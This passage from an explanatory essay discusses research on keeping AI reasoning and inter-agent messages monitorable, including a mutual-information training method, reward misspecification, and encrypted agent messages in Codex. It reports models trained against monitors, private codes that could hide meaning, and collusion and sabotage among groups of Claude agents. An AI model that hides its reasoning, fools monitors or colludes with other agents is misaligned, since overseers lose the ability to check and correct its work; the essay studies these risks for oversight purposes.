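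### Can training keep the reasoning honest?

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* argues that reinforcement learning on checkable answers can make reasoning easier to monitor, even when no one is aiming for that. The choice of reward seems to matter. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that reasoning becomes less monitorable when the reward fails to capture what the designers want. The paper lists other suspected causes, including that the same model writes both the reasoning and the rewarded output, so training on the output can change the reasoning too. Recursive systems with shared weights have this problem at every level of the tree.

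Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a possible repair. They add a stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. The measure is mutual information,

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C),

where C is the reasoning, Y is the output and H is uncertainty, measured in bits. Suppose a model approves half of a set of requests. If its reasoning always reveals the decision, it provides one bit of information. If the reasoning reads the same either way, it provides none.

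The method needs no monitor during training, so the model can't learn to fool one. Bakker and Anwar tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, including one that had been trained against a monitor, and monitoring improved for all three. The formula alone doesn't guarantee plain language, because a private code can also carry one bit. The tests with monitors are therefore the more important result. The same reward could in principle apply to a sub-agent's report, but they worked with the reasoning of single models.

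### Messages between agents

Delegation in a tree may be the easiest kind of teamwork to keep readable. Anthropic finds that agents work together efficiently when they treat each other as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but have more trouble as long-lived peers with their own goals. In experiments with groups of Claude agents, it also found collusion, sabotage and poor coordination.

Language can also drift among peer agents. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) recounts a Guardian report on simulated towns run by Emergence, a New York AI company. Within days, agents built on several companies' models had developed their own phrases. They used one, "The ledger remembers", more than 5,000 times to warn that others would consult the record of an agent's conduct. People who read the transcripts could not at first understand much of the surrounding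 conversation.

The phrases seem to have spread through the agents' conversations and accumulated memories, so keeping a model's weights fixed may not be enough to keep its messages clear. Unlike those agents, a new sub-agent starts with an empty context, so its instructions have to make sense without any shared slang.

None of these studies directly compares how easily people can check scaffolded and trained delegation. OpenAI's studies and Bakker and Anwar's examine the reasoning of individual models, while the experiments that trained models to delegate compared scores, speed and cost. A direct test would run one model in the same scaffold before and after such training, plant errors in some sub-agents' work, and count how many a reviewer could find by reading the messages. The worry that training makes delegated work harder to check is reasonable, but it has not been tested directly.

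Developers can also make messages unreadable by encrypting them, which requires no training. In June 2026, OpenAI changed its coding agent Codex to encrypt the messages between agents in a new multi-agent mode. In *Regression*, a public bug report, the user ignatremizov objected that this removed the readable record of which tasks the agents had delegated. The agents may still write to each other in plain English, but the person running them can no longer use that record to check their work.
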